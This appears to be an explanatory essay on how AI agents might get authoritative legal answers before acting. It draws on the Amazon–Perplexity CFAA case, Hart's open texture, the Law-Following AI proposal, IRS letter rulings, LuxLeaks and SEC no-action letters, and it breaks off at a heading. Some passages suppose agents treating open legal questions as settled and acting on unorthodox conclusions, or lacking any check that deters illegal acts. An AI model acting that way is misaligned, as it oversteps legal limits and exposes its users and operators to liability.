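# Advance rulings, no-action letters and escalation routes for AI agents facing legal uncertainty

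## Asking what the law requires before acting

A person or firm that does not know whether a planned act is lawful can sometimes get an official answer before going ahead. Tax authorities rule on proposed transactions, the staff of some regulators write that they would not recommend enforcement, and courts in some cases declare the parties' rights without issuing an order. AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions such as buying, filing or sending on someone's behalf, face the same doubts. An agent can then go ahead, refuse, or hand the decision to a human, which is called escalation. Somebody has to decide in advance what triggers escalation, who answers, and how far anyone can rely on the answer.

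### A shopping agent on Amazon

Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser named Comet with an optional agent, the Assistant, which will shop on Amazon.com if its user asks. Suppose a user tells the agent to buy a kettle through the user's Amazon account, but Amazon has told Perplexity in a formal letter that it does not want the agent on its site. Is the purchase lawful?

Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal hacking statute. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains that Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorization or beyond it, obtained information, and caused at least $5,000 in losses within a year. The case depended on the meaning of "accessed".

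On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney found "strong evidence" of a violation by Perplexity. The law firm Jones Day's commentary, *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), reports that she barred the company from using AI agents on Amazon's systems and ordered it to destroy the data they had collected, but that the appeals court suspended the order while it heard the case. The Ninth Circuit threw the order out on August 4. Judge Smith's opinion in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026) treats Perplexity's Assistant as a tool that takes screenshots of what the browser has already displayed, sends them to Perplexity's servers and gets navigation instructions back. The court therefore concluded that it was "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers", as quoted in the law firm Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026).

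Both sides had relied on earlier cases, but the panel found that none fit cleanly. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, repeats a description of the March ruling as "a shockingly poor effort". That may be fair, but a federal judge issued the ruling after hearing argument from both sides and with a precedent to work from. If an agent had asked a careful lawyer in March whether it could buy the kettle, the lawyer would rightly have given a hedged answer.

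The Ninth Circuit's August ruling did not settle the matter. The court left it in place in September, as MediaPost reported in *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026), but the panel had decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win, and sent the case back. The Ninth Circuit was also the first federal appeals court to apply the CFAA to AI agents, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), so other federal appeals courts remain free to disagree. The law firm Pearl Cohen notes that the judges expressly left aside tort claims and Amazon's power to keep agents out through its terms of service.

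### Why rules leave questions open

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the best-known explanation in 1961, in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*. A rule that bans vehicles from a park clearly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers roller skates or a child's electric toy car. Hart called this uncertainty at the edges "open texture", and he thought every general rule has it, however smoothly the rule works in ordinary cases.

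He traced it to two handicaps that all rule-makers share. They cannot foresee every combination of facts, and so their own aim is partly unformed. Whoever banned cars for the sake of quiet never decided how much quiet to trade for children's fun, so whoever first applies the rule to a toy car has to make that choice. Canons of interpretation help only so far, since they are general rules that also need interpreting. "Access" in the hacking statute fits this pattern. It has plain cases, such as a stranger breaking into a company's server, but Congress wrote the statute decades before anyone could have software shop for them.

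Even plain words can leave room for argument. In a 1958 exchange with Hart about a rule against vehicles in the park, Lon Fuller asked about a military truck in perfect working order that patriots want to mount there as a war memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, explains that Fuller was challenging the idea that language alone fixes the clear cases, because he thought nobody could tell whether the rule covered the truck without asking what the rule was for. Lawyers still disagree over text and purpose, and an agent has to settle on an approach. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) records that scholars at the Cambridge workshop asked whether a law-abiding agent should be a textualist or a purposivist.

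Some laws are deliberately vague. When legislators cannot list the acts they want to forbid, they write a standard instead, such as "reasonable" care on the road or disclosure of "material" facts to investors, and leave people to apply it. Hart acknowledged that people may learn what the standard required only when a court finds they broke it. He also described an arrangement for standards like a "fair rate" or a "safe system" of work, in which nobody faces sanctions until an administrative body has specified what the words mean for a given industry. An official answer before the act similarly clarifies the standard, but only for whoever asked.

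Legal sources can also conflict. Two levels of the same court system can disagree, as they did over Comet. Amazon also sued under a California statute whose definition of access may be wider than the federal one. For software, there is an earlier question of whose law applies. In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) list the candidates: where the system operates, where its servers are, where its developer or deployer is, or where the people it affects live. They add that nobody has settled who gets to choose.

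Most of an agent's purchases, filings and messages will be plain cases, where the law is clear, and a route for resolving legal uncertainty would be useless if it treated each of them as a hard case. Hart accused the American legal realists of seeing law as mostly doubt because they generalised from the hard appeals that lawyers find interesting. Schauer notes that one of the realists, Karl Llewellyn, saw the problem himself and compared litigated cases to homicidal mania or sleeping sickness, as exceptions to normal life.

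### Three states of not knowing

"The agent is unsure what the law is" can describe three situations that call for different remedies.

- **The answer is settled and the agent does not know it.** How much loss must a plaintiff show under the CFAA? At least $5,000 in a year. The remedy is to look it up.
- **The answer is hard but findable.** Once the Ninth Circuit had decided who "accesses" Amazon, did California's wider definition change the result? The panel read the definition together with the prohibition, saw that the prohibition still reaches only a person who causes unauthorized access, and held that the two claims stand or fall together. That takes work, but careful lawyers doing the same work would probably converge. More effort, or a second reader, is the remedy.
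- **The question is open.** Competent lawyers who know all the facts could defend different answers, and no authority has settled it. In March 2026 the Assistant's "access" was such a question. Further research would have produced a better memo on each side.

Better models shrink the first two groups. Lawfare notes that OpenAI's o3 was already earning A+ grades on law school exams in 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. They help much less with open questions, which need a decision from someone entitled to make it. The practical danger is that an agent will confuse hard questions with open ones. An agent that mistakes an open question for a hard one will reason its way to a confident answer and act on it, while the reverse mistake will lead it to ask people questions it could have answered itself. Researchers have begun to test whether models can tell the difference.

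### Dworkin's objection

The third group, open questions, may not exist. Ronald Dworkin, a critic of Hart, held that even hard cases have right answers, and *No Right Answer?* (Dworkin 1978) tries to refute two versions of the contrary view. The first supposes a gap between, say, valid and invalid contracts, into which some agreements fall. The second allows no such gap but holds that some legal claims are neither true nor false, for instance because the words are vague. Dworkin has a good reply on vagueness. Vague words need not make vague law, because a legal system can have principles for deciding what a vague statute contributes to it. If he is right, open questions have answers that are very hard to find, and a capable enough agent could work them out without asking anyone.

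Even if he is right, the agent's user still has a problem, because being correct doesn't protect anyone from a court that disagrees. Judge Chesney and the Ninth Circuit cannot both have found the right answer, yet an order from either has legal force until a court lifts it. Judgments of the European Court of Human Rights can also bind even if they are mistaken. *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law* (Steging and Zbiegień, 2025) describes how a judgment by one of the court's seven-judge Chambers binds unless the seventeen-judge Grand Chamber overturns it, which it sometimes does.

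Amazon has no reason to accept Perplexity's reading of the statute just because Perplexity's software reached it, and Amazon's own software could reach a different one. Ending such a dispute takes an answer from someone with authority over both companies. Dworkin's view implies that this person should look for the best reading of the law and not simply pick the result they like. That seems right, but it doesn't remove the need to ask them.

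### What a person can get before acting

Someone who does ask can come away with four quite different things.

| What the asker gets | Who gives it | Whom it binds | Who can still disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private advice | A lawyer | Nobody | Regulators, courts and the other side |
| A binding ruling (an advance ruling, such as the private letter ruling that the US Internal Revenue Service issues to one taxpayer) | The authority that applies the rule | That authority, towards that asker, on the facts stated | Other authorities and private parties |
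| A promise not to enforce (a no-action letter) | A regulator's staff | At most the staff who wrote it, and more in practice than in law | The regulator's own heads, other agencies, private plaintiffs and courts |
| A judgment (a declaratory judgment) | A court | The parties to the case | A higher court on appeal, and people who were not parties |

In a no-action letter, staff state only that they would not recommend enforcement on the facts described, so "promise" overstates it. Legal advice is more useful than its row in the table suggests, because a good lawyer prevents a lot of trouble and a record of having asked can help show good faith.

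Which column matters most depends on who is likely to take action against the asker. If federal prosecutors had promised Perplexity in writing not to prosecute, Amazon, a private company with its own right to sue, could still have sued. A declaratory judgment against Amazon would have helped. A taxpayer is in nearly the opposite position, because the likely opponent is the authority that issues the ruling. An escalation route that returns "approved" without recording which of the four answers the approval is based on loses most of the information.

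### Law-following AI

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) is the proposal that applies these questions most directly to AI. It calls for agents that are loyal to the people they work for, but only within the law. Such an agent would refuse illegal orders and would not use illegal means to a lawful end. If told to find out what a rival charges, for example, it would not break into the rival's systems. The paper argues most strongly for applying this to agents that do government work, where lawsuits after the fact are a weak check. The law would impose duties on the agents directly, without making them legal persons or giving them rights.

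One reason to guide AI agents by law rather than ethics is democratic legitimacy. Another is that law, unlike ethics, has established processes for authoritatively resolving disputes about what it means. But courts usually rule after the act, and the agent has to decide before it. This second advantage therefore depends on whether the agent can use such a process in advance or predict its outcome.

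O'Keefe and colleagues take seriously the idea that an AI agent should judge whether an act is legal by predicting how a court would probably rule. An agent relying purely on its own reading of the law might reach radically unorthodox conclusions and act on them. Prediction at least ties the agent to a human source of authority. Federal judges do something similar when they predict how a state's highest court would decide a point of state law. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that the approach has limits. Some rules that bind the executive branch will probably never come before a court, and the agent must not count its chances of bribing the judge or winning a pardon as reasons to think an act legal.

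An agent that forecasts rulings must also choose which court to predict. Steging and Zbiegień trained models on European fair-trial cases, varying only how the training treated the Chamber's decisions. Models that took those decisions as correct did no better than chance at predicting the Grand Chamber. Models trained only on Grand Chamber decisions did somewhat better at predicting that court, but no better than chance at predicting the Chamber. The test set held only 34 Grand Chamber cases and scores varied widely between runs, so the result is suggestive at most. The same problem arises in the Comet litigation, however, where perfect forecasts of the district court and the Ninth Circuit would have given opposite advice. Even a good forecast belongs in the first row of the table, because it is private advice that the agent gives itself and it binds nobody.

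An agent could instead ask a human lawyer. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that it probably should in some situations, but warn that a duty to do so at every legal question would "dramatically decrease its efficiency", and that a large, unavoidable loss of efficiency would make the whole proposal much less attractive. They expect agents to rely mostly on AI legal reasoning. That is plausible when the answer is settled and can be found. For open questions, somebody still has to decide which are worth a human's time and who should answer them. O'Keefe has called one candidate for answering them the "Counselor".

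### When the asker is an agent

The existing channels developed around people and firms, who act slowly, ask once, and bear the consequences of their own mistakes. An agent can buy a kettle in seconds, while nearly five months passed between Judge Chesney's order and its reversal. A company planning a merger can build a wait into its timetable, but a shopper who has to wait will close the browser. Operators, the people or organisations that deploy agents and are legally responsible for what the agents do, will therefore be under steady pressure to let the agent guess.

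Many copies of one agent can face the same legal question at once, and if they all guess the same wrong answer, they will all break the law. A single good answer could serve every copy whose facts match, and would cost much less than sending each copy to a lawyer. But whoever gives that answer gains unusual power. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine one district judge changing the law for every law-following agent at once, and suggest that a panel of judges drawn at random from around the country should hear such disputes first. The March order showed this power on a smaller scale, when one judge's reading of "access" was enough to bar a whole company's agents from Amazon.

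The most fundamental difference between people and AI agents here is liability. People ask first largely because they fear the penalty. According to Lawfare, agents built merely to do what their principals intend would by default lack the fear of prison or disgrace that keeps human officials in line. Designers therefore have to build in the disposition to ask. Kolt and colleagues note that AI systems are not currently legal actors, so any protection from an official answer must attach to a person or a firm. In Comet's case, it is not obvious which. If the user is the one accessing Amazon, the user is presumably also liable if the access turns out to be unauthorized, but Perplexity built the agent and is far better placed to notice the question and pay for an answer.

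## How to get an advance tax ruling, and why few taxpayers ask

Tax authorities in most rich countries will tell a taxpayer in advance how they would tax a planned deal. In 1988, thirteen of the twenty OECD countries in one survey offered these advance rulings, and by 2005 twenty-eight of thirty did. *Resolving Legal Uncertainty* (Givati, 2009) reports these figures and shows that American taxpayers rarely request such rulings, even though they seem to offer what an uncertain taxpayer needs. The reasons matter to anyone designing a way for AI agents to get legal questions answered.

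### A private letter ruling from start to finish

Suppose a furniture maker wants to spin off its delivery business by giving its shareholders the shares of a new company. If the spin-off meets the conditions in the tax code, nobody owes tax on it. Otherwise, the shareholders owe tax on a dividend, the company owes tax on a gain, and the shareholders may sue the managers. Before the spin-off, the company can ask the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) for a private letter ruling. The IRS updates the rules for these requests every year and published the 2026 version, Revenue Procedure 2026-1, in its *Internal Revenue Bulletin* (2025).

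The company must identify itself by name and taxpayer number, describe its business and its reasons for the deal, attach copies of the relevant contracts, and state every fact that bears on the transaction. The request itself has to analyse any important facts in those contracts. The company must also say whether the law is uncertain, whether the IRS has already ruled on a similar issue for it or a related party, and whether any pending bill could change the answer.

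The request must then give the company's own view of the tax result and the authorities that support it. The IRS strongly encourages the company to disclose authorities against its view too, and can refuse to rule if it asks for them and gets no reply. Finally, a company officer with personal knowledge of the facts must declare under penalties of perjury that the facts are "true, correct, and complete". The company's lawyer cannot sign this declaration, nor can an officer whose only job is to obtain rulings. An AI agent could draft the whole request, but a person who knows the business would still have to sign the declaration.

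The standard fee in 2026 is $43,700, and the company pays it before filing. Smaller businesses pay much less, as The Tax Adviser's *IRS renews corporate tax opportunities with letter rulings* notes.

Within 21 days of the request reaching the right IRS branch, someone there contacts the company and, where possible, says whether they will recommend the ruling it wants. This early opinion does not bind the IRS. The branch may also suggest minor changes to the deal that would bring a favourable answer. If it asks for more information, the company has 21 days to reply. If the company misses that deadline without an extension, the IRS closes the file and charges a second fee to reopen it. Under the IRS's *Rev. Proc. 2023-26* (2023), the company can also discuss the issues at a conference, though it is generally entitled to only one.

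Near the end, the branch tells the company by telephone or in person what it has concluded. If the conclusion is unfavorable, the company has ten days to withdraw the request before the IRS issues an adverse ruling. If the company withdraws, the IRS keeps the papers and generally sends a memo to the officials who could audit the company, sometimes with its views on the issue. It generally sends no memo if the company abandons the deal, or withdraws before the office has formed an adverse opinion. Between 2002 and 2006, taxpayers made an average of 1,652 requests a year and withdrew about 320 of them, according to figures the IRS gave Givati.

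When Givati wrote, few rulings took less than 90 days, and hard ones could take up to a year. The IRS normally takes requests in the order they arrive, and it does not expedite a request because of a closing date the parties chose themselves. Countryman and Fattman (2024), in *IRS expands fast track for some corporate letter rulings*, report that the IRS began a separate fast track for corporate deals as a pilot in 2022, aiming to rule within 12 weeks, and made it permanent in 2023.

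The IRS sends the finished ruling to the company and a copy to the officials who would audit the company. It also publishes the text after removing names, addresses and identifying numbers. The company can ask the IRS to delete more details and to delay publication while the deal is still under way.

Only the taxpayer that asked for the ruling may rely on it, and only if it carries out the deal substantially as described. The IRS can revoke a ruling that was wrong or that a change in the law has made outdated, but it generally does not do so retroactively unless the important facts have changed. A taxpayer that wants more certainty can ask for a closing agreement, which is final unless someone shows fraud, malfeasance or misrepresentation of a material fact.

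### Questions the IRS will not answer

A taxpayer can do all this properly and still get no answer. The IRS publishes lists of subjects on which it will not rule or ordinarily does not, one for domestic matters and another for international ones. Bloomberg Tax's *Updated List of Matters IRS Will Not Issue Letter Rulings, Determination Letters* (2026) reports the latest revision of the international list. Revenue Procedure 2026-1 adds several general refusals:

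- **Questions that are too easy.** With exceptions for certain corporate deals, the IRS does not issue "comfort" rulings on points that published law already settles clearly.
- **Questions about plans that are not firm.** A taxpayer cannot describe three versions of a deal and ask which one works, or ask about a hypothetical.
- **Questions that turn on disputed facts.** The IRS ordinarily will not say, for instance, which of two firms is a worker's employer.
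- **Questions already in dispute.** If the same issue from an earlier year is under audit or in court, the IRS ordinarily waits.
- **Questions about someone else's tax.** A business cannot ask how the IRS would tax its customers unless its own tax position is also at stake.

The last refusal would matter to a company selling a tax-filing agent. The company has good reason to ask one question on behalf of its million users, but the answer would concern their tax, not its own. Trade associations face a similar rule when they ask on behalf of their members. They can suggest topics for a published revenue ruling, which gives everyone the IRS's view, but they cannot make the IRS write one.

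The IRS can also decline to rule because it lacks staff. It generally won't rule on an issue that it can't readily resolve without first publishing a regulation or other guidance, though it may use its "best efforts" on an uncertain question if it thinks a ruling would serve tax administration. Advance rulings therefore work best for moderately difficult questions, and the IRS may refuse to rule on an open one. The taxpayer usually can't ask a court instead, because Congress has excluded most federal tax questions from declaratory judgments.

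### What the IRS reopened in May 2026

The IRS often changes which questions it will answer, as it has for corporate deals like the furniture maker's. The IRS's *Rev. Proc. 2026-21* (2026) describes the changes. In 2001 the IRS would say whether most kinds of reorganisation qualified for tax-free treatment only if the deal raised a significant legal issue, in which case it ruled on the whole deal. It began ruling on single issues within spin-offs in 2009, and from 2013 it ruled only on single issues for both reorganisations and spin-offs. It brought back whole-deal rulings for spin-offs in 2017. In 2024 it extended them to other reorganisations and stopped ruling on single issues.

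Companies disliked having to submit an entire transaction to the IRS to resolve one doubt. In March 2026 the New York State Bar Association urged the IRS to resume single-issue rulings. Bloomberg Law's *Bar Group Urges IRS to Resume ‘Significant Issue’ Letter Rulings* (2026) reports the association's view that taxpayers were reluctant to request rulings, partly because IRS policy had shifted back and forth and partly because they feared a longer wait.

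The IRS agreed, and for requests arriving after May 5, 2026, a company can again ask about one "significant issue" in a reorganisation, spin-off or similar deal. It has to state the issue as narrowly as possible, show that the tax treatment depends on the answer, and explain why the closest legal authorities do not resolve it. The furniture maker could therefore ask about the one condition that worries its lawyers and represent that it meets the others.

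This should make asking cheaper and quicker, but the answer covers less. The IRS will state in the ruling that it has no opinion on the rest of the deal, and it reserves the right to rule on any other part, including against the company. A firm will still hesitate to ask if the deal has a second weakness that it hopes nobody notices.

### How few people ask

Givati searched a legal database for every private letter ruling since 1980. The IRS issued 5,782 rulings in 1981 and 1,436 in 2007, a fall of three quarters. In 2007 taxpayers filed 30,869 tax cases in court and 79,479 appeals within the IRS, or about 21 court cases and 55 internal appeals for every ruling.

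The gap is less puzzling than it looks. Many tax disputes are about what happened or what a taxpayer can prove, and the IRS often refuses to rule on such questions. Tax lawyers also read published rulings to learn what the IRS thinks, so one letter can answer a question for many other taxpayers in similar situations, even though they cannot formally rely on it.

Current numbers are harder to find because the IRS's *Internal Revenue Service Data Book, 2025* does not list letter rulings separately. IRS lawyers closed 4,741 "guidance and assistance" cases in the 2025 fiscal year, a category that appears to include letter rulings but also covers regulations, treaties and letters to Congress. The office that handles corporate deals closed 180 of them. The number of letter rulings must be well below 4,741, while IRS lawyers received 19,189 new Tax Court cases and 474 refund suits that year, so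 the imbalance that Givati found has evidently lasted.

One widely available count of ruling requests is misleading. The National Taxpayers Union Foundation's *How IRS Fee Increases Are Hurting Tax Compliance and Administration* reports that requests fell from 1,228 in 2014 to 420 in 2015, and attributes the fall to higher fees. The figures come from an IRS table on technical activities and voluntary compliance. The 2025 edition lists only 78 requests and, according to its footnote, counts only those handled by the programme for employee retirement plans. The series is therefore probably a poor guide to letter rulings in general, and a fall of two thirds in one year looks more like a change in who handled the work than a response to higher fees.

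### Do fees explain it?

Fees for rulings have risen. The IRS charged nothing for a ruling until 1987, and by 2007 it charged $10,000. The top rate rose from $14,000 in 2010 to $38,000 in 2024, according to the National Taxpayers Union Foundation's *IRS User Fees* (2024), and has increased since.

Givati doubts that fees explain why so few taxpayers request rulings. In 1989, when a ruling cost no more than $600, the IRS issued only 3,920. From 1993 to 2006 the fee kept rising, but the number of rulings stayed roughly level. Givati also doubts that lawyers' bills explain much, since a taxpayer with a difficult deal pays for tax advice anyway and can reuse the research in the request.

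That argument is convincing for a large company but less so for a small one. A flat fee is the same whether a taxpayer has $60,000 or $60 million at stake. Glenn Frost, an accountant quoted by the National Taxpayers Union Foundation, says clients with less money in dispute find the fees prohibitive. Senator Marsha Blackburn proposed capping them at $1,900 for individuals earning under $5 million a year. In 2016 Nina Olson, then the official representing taxpayers' interests inside the IRS, asked why the agency charged at all for helping people obey the law, which she regarded as its core job.

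### Five reasons to keep quiet and two to ask

Givati's main explanation for why few taxpayers request rulings is strategic. A taxpayer facing an ambiguous law can ask the IRS for a ruling or file a return that takes the favourable reading without asking. Five factors make filing without asking attractive.

1. **Inspection.** The IRS audits few returns, but it reads every ruling request.
2. **Detection.** Even an auditor who opens the return may miss the doubtful point. A request puts that point on the first page.
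3. **Expertise.** Specialists at the national office write rulings, while less specialised staff in the field conduct audits. A taxpayer can appeal a mistake that costs money and stay silent about one that saves it, so a less expert examiner is better for the taxpayer.
4. **Precedent.** By statute nobody may cite a letter ruling as precedent, but lawyers and courts cite them anyway, and the IRS has some duty to treat similar taxpayers alike. It may therefore refuse in a published ruling what it would quietly allow in an audit.
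5. **Commitment.** A taxpayer who has already done the deal cannot back out of it, and so has more reason to fight a bad decision in court. If the IRS fears losing and setting a precedent, it may give way.

Givati uses a numerical example to illustrate the fifth and least obvious reason. Suppose a deal will earn $100,000 before tax, and the tax is either $20,000 or $80,000. A court would have an 80% chance of choosing $80,000, so the expected tax after litigation is $68,000. The taxpayer could instead choose a different deal that earns $40,000 after tax.

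If the taxpayer asks first and the IRS says the tax is $80,000, the taxpayer drops the deal and takes the safe $40,000, because going ahead and fighting would leave only $32,000 on average. The IRS never has to defend its view in court. But if the taxpayer has already done the deal, the safe $40,000 is no longer available. Accepting the IRS's view would leave $20,000 and fighting would leave $32,000 on average, so the taxpayer fights. If the IRS expects this and does not want this particular case in court, it may accept the lower tax.

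Taxpayers do have two reasons to ask. A taxpayer who gets a ruling and follows it avoids penalties. Asking can also work as a threat, because the IRS has a reason to say yes if it knows that a refusal will push the taxpayer into a different deal that yields less tax.

Givati thinks that avoiding penalties and being able to threaten a different deal are both usually weak reasons to ask for a ruling. Tax evasion is a crime only if the taxpayer knowingly breaks a legal duty, and the 75% civil penalty for fraud also requires intent. The ordinary 20% penalty generally spares a taxpayer whose position had reasonable support, even if it was more likely than not to lose. Following a lawyer's advice is often a defence too. Threatening to do a different deal works only when that deal would bring in less tax.

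Taxpayers do ask for a ruling when being wrong would cost far more than the tax they hoped to save. In 2007, 123 of the rulings concerned either spin-offs, where a mistake can be ruinous even without a penalty, or transactions by private foundations, whose managers can owe tax personally.

### What if the IRS audited every return?

The first of the five reasons looks decisive for most people. In 2007 the IRS audited about 1% of individual and corporate returns, and coverage now appears lower. By September 2025 it had examined 0.36% of individual returns and 0.57% of corporate returns for the tax years 2015 to 2023. But for corporations with at least $20 billion in assets, the figure for 2021 was 36%.

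Adding an audit rate to Givati's example shows how strong the effect is. Suppose the IRS would contest the deal whenever it audited, and leave aside fees, penalties and legal costs. With a 1% chance of an audit, a taxpayer who files for the lower tax keeps about $79,500 on average. A taxpayer who asks first keeps $80,000 if the IRS agrees and $40,000 if it refuses. Asking is therefore as good as filing only if the taxpayer is about 99% sure of a favourable ruling, and someone that sure has little need for one. Even a taxpayer certain of a refusal would do better by filing without asking, unless the chance of an audit were above 83%. The standard fee would cancel out the entire $40,000 benefit of a favourable ruling.

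Universal audits would remove this incentive, but most of the others would survive.

| Reason not to ask | If the IRS audited every return | If auditors also found every issue and matched the national office's expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Gone | Gone |
| Detection | Remains | Gone |
| Expertise | Remains | Gone |
| Precedent | Remains | Remains |
| Commitment | Remains and matters more | Remains and matters more |

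Commitment would matter more under universal audits because, at today's audit rates, the IRS rarely has to choose between conceding and going to court. Both reasons to ask for a ruling would also grow stronger. Taxpayers would fear a penalty more if an audit were certain, and their threat to choose another deal would be more credible if they could no longer save the tax by going ahead without asking.

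Large companies provide a partial test of these reasons. In 2004 the IRS audited all of the largest corporations in several industries, and Givati relied on the other four reasons to explain why such firms might still not ask for a ruling. Precedent is probably not the main obstacle, judging by advance pricing agreements, in which a multinational and the IRS agree beforehand how the company will price sales between its own subsidiaries. Congress made these agreements confidential in 1999, so they set no visible precedent, but they were still rare. A $50,000 fee and a median wait of 28 months in 2006 probably discouraged some companies too. The IRS concluded 144 agreements in the 2025 fiscal year.

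Givati inferred these reasons from incentives and did not ask taxpayers why they stayed away. The reasons involving precedent and commitment also assume that the IRS cares about revenue when it interprets the law. The five reasons explain why requests are few better than why they have fallen, since most of the reasons applied in 1981 too. The IRS has stopped ruling on whole areas, which must account for some of the decline. The New York bar's complaint points to delay and changing policy, which Givati does not list.

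Still, the problem is not limited to tax. If asking exposes people to scrutiny they could avoid by staying silent, those with the most doubtful plans have the strongest reason not to ask. A company deploying AI agents may have similar reasons to stop its agents from asking.

### When does an authority gain from answering?

An authority also has to decide whether rulings are worth offering. *Boon or Bane?* (2017), by Markus Diller and co-authors, models the choice from both sides. The taxpayer has a maximum fee they would pay for certainty, and the authority has a minimum fee it would accept for a ruling. A ruling happens only if the taxpayer's maximum is above the authority's minimum.

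An advance ruling may not be worth its fee. If the taxpayer and the tax authority agree on the odds and neither minds risk, a ruling replaces an uncertain tax bill with its average, which leaves no gain to cover the fee. A ruling may still be worth paying for if the taxpayer dislikes risk enough or would drop a worthwhile investment without it. In the model of Diller and co-authors, an authority that cares only about revenue benefits mainly when rulings make audits cheaper or reveal doubtful issues it would otherwise miss. Without such a benefit, it may set the fee so high that nobody applies.

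The IRS learns about doubtful deals from ruling requests, which helps the IRS but can hurt the taxpayer. This exposure is behind Givati's first two reasons for not asking. A lower fee can offset some of the harm. An authority could also promise not to use what it learns from a withdrawn request, but the IRS does nearly the opposite by sending its memo to the auditors.

### LuxLeaks

Luxembourg had the opposite problem, because asking for a ruling was too attractive. In November 2014, in what became known as LuxLeaks, the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published 548 rulings that the accounting firm PwC had obtained from the country's tax office for more than 340 companies between 2002 and 2010. Many approved structures that moved a multinational's profits into Luxembourg from countries with higher taxes, and some companies paid less than 1% tax on those profits.

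Most of the reasons that deter an American taxpayer from asking for a ruling had disappeared. Companies had little to fear from showing their plans to an office that was likely to approve them. Because the rulings were secret, a generous one set no public precedent, and the countries losing revenue could not object to it. A ruling is supposed to tell a taxpayer what the law already requires, but here it could work as a favour to companies with good advisers.

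Favourable treatment was not necessarily illegal. The European Commission ordered Luxembourg to recover tax from Fiat, Amazon and Engie because it considered their rulings unlawful state aid, but the EU's highest court ruled against the Commission in all three cases. Luxembourg prosecuted two former PwC employees, Antoine Deltour and Raphaël Halet, for leaking the documents. Luxembourg's top court overturned Deltour's conviction for the leak in 2018, and the European Court of Human Rights held in 2023 that Halet's conviction had violated his freedom of expression.

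Cross-border rulings have become less secret. In December 2015, EU governments adopted a directive under which their tax authorities have automatically sent each other information on these rulings since 2017. At about the same time, the OECD made the exchange of several types of ruling an international standard. The standard's influence is visible in Revenue Procedure 2026-1, in which the IRS asks applicants with related parties abroad to say whether the ruling concerns any of five subjects, including transfer pricing and reductions in taxable profit that do not appear in the accounts.

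These rules keep other tax authorities informed, but not the public. The United States went further in the 1970s. After the IRS lost two freedom-of-information cases over its letter rulings, Congress required it to publish the rulings with identifying details removed. Publication makes favours harder to hide, but it also creates Givati's fourth reason not to ask, because the IRS becomes more careful about saying yes when everyone can read the answer.

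Luxembourg now has a more formal system. Since 2015, companies have paid a fee of €3,000 to €10,000 to have a committee consider their requests, and a ruling lasts at most five years. The fee is far below the American standard rate, but few companies ask there either. The Luxembourg news outlet Delano reports that the tax office issued 72 advance decisions in 2020, 84 in 2021 and 67 in 2022, well below the numbers of a few years earlier. Some companies evidently value a ruling less if other governments will see it than if it is secret, although the new fee and stricter tax laws probably reduced demand as well.

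## How no-action letters work, and what happens when a regulator stops issuing them

A no-action letter from the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, is weaker than an IRS letter ruling, which binds the IRS. Companies nevertheless treated no-action letters as nearly as good as a ruling, and they sent the staff hundreds of requests a year about proposals that shareholders wanted put to a vote. Between November 2025 and August 2026 the staff stopped answering those requests. This created an imperfect natural experiment in what people do when a regulator stops giving answers.

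### From request to published reply

A firm that wants a no-action letter writes to the SEC division in charge of the relevant rule. The firm describes its plan, explains why it thinks the plan is lawful, and asks the staff to confirm that they would not recommend enforcement action. Staff lawyers study the facts and the law, ask for more information if they need it, and reply. The SEC then publishes the request and the reply.

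Letters on shareholder proposals followed a tighter procedure under Rule 14a-8. The rule lets eligible shareholders put a proposal into the company's own proxy materials, the documents that tell shareholders what they will vote on at the annual meeting. A company can leave a proposal out if the shareholder missed a procedural requirement, or if one of the thirteen substantive exclusions described in the Congressional Research Service's *The Shareholder Proposal Rule* applies. Suppose a shareholder of a supermarket chain asks for a report on deforestation, and the chain thinks this falls under the exclusion for "ordinary business", meaning matters best left to managers. Until late 2025, the dispute went like this:

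1. At least 80 days before filing its final proxy materials, the chain sent the SEC staff the proposal and its reasons for leaving it out, citing recent authority where it could. If an argument depended on state or foreign law, the chain added a lawyer's opinion. The shareholder got a copy.
2. The shareholder could write to the staff to dispute the chain's reasons.
3. Staff lawyers compared the arguments with the rule, the SEC's guidance and earlier letters.
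4. They replied either that they would not recommend enforcement if the chain left the proposal out, or that they could not agree with its reasons.
5. The SEC posted the correspondence on its website.

In the 2025 season the staff answered 290 such requests, agreeing with the company in 201 and refusing in 89, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn's *Shareholder Proposal Developments During The 2026 Proxy Season* (2026). One advantage of the procedure over a tax ruling was that the other party to the dispute could take part.

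### What the letter does not do

A no-action letter does not bind courts, private plaintiffs or the Commission, whose members decide whether to bring an enforcement case. A shareholder can therefore still sue a company that has left out their proposal, and it is uncertain how much the letter would help the company's defence.

In a footnote to their November 2025 statement, SEC staff called earlier no-action letters informal and non-binding and warned against treating them as decisive either way, according to JD Supra's *SEC Division of Corporation Finance Announces Streamlined Rule 14a-8 Process*. A company could reasonably leave out a shareholder proposal even if the staff had once refused to agree with a similar exclusion.

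Companies, investors and proxy advisers (the firms that tell large investors how to vote) generally accepted the staff's decisions, according to Gerber and Gim's *The 2026 Shareholder Proposal Exclusion Experience and Takeaways for the 2027 Season* (2026). Investors who would have liked to vote on a proposal did not hold its exclusion against a company that had a letter. Shareholders filed fewer than 30 lawsuits over excluded proposals in the 50 years before 2026, according to Jones Day's *Shareholder Proposal Litigation Increases Following the SEC's Revised Rule 14a-8 Process* (2026). The staff handled about ten times that many requests in a single season.

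### Law made by letter

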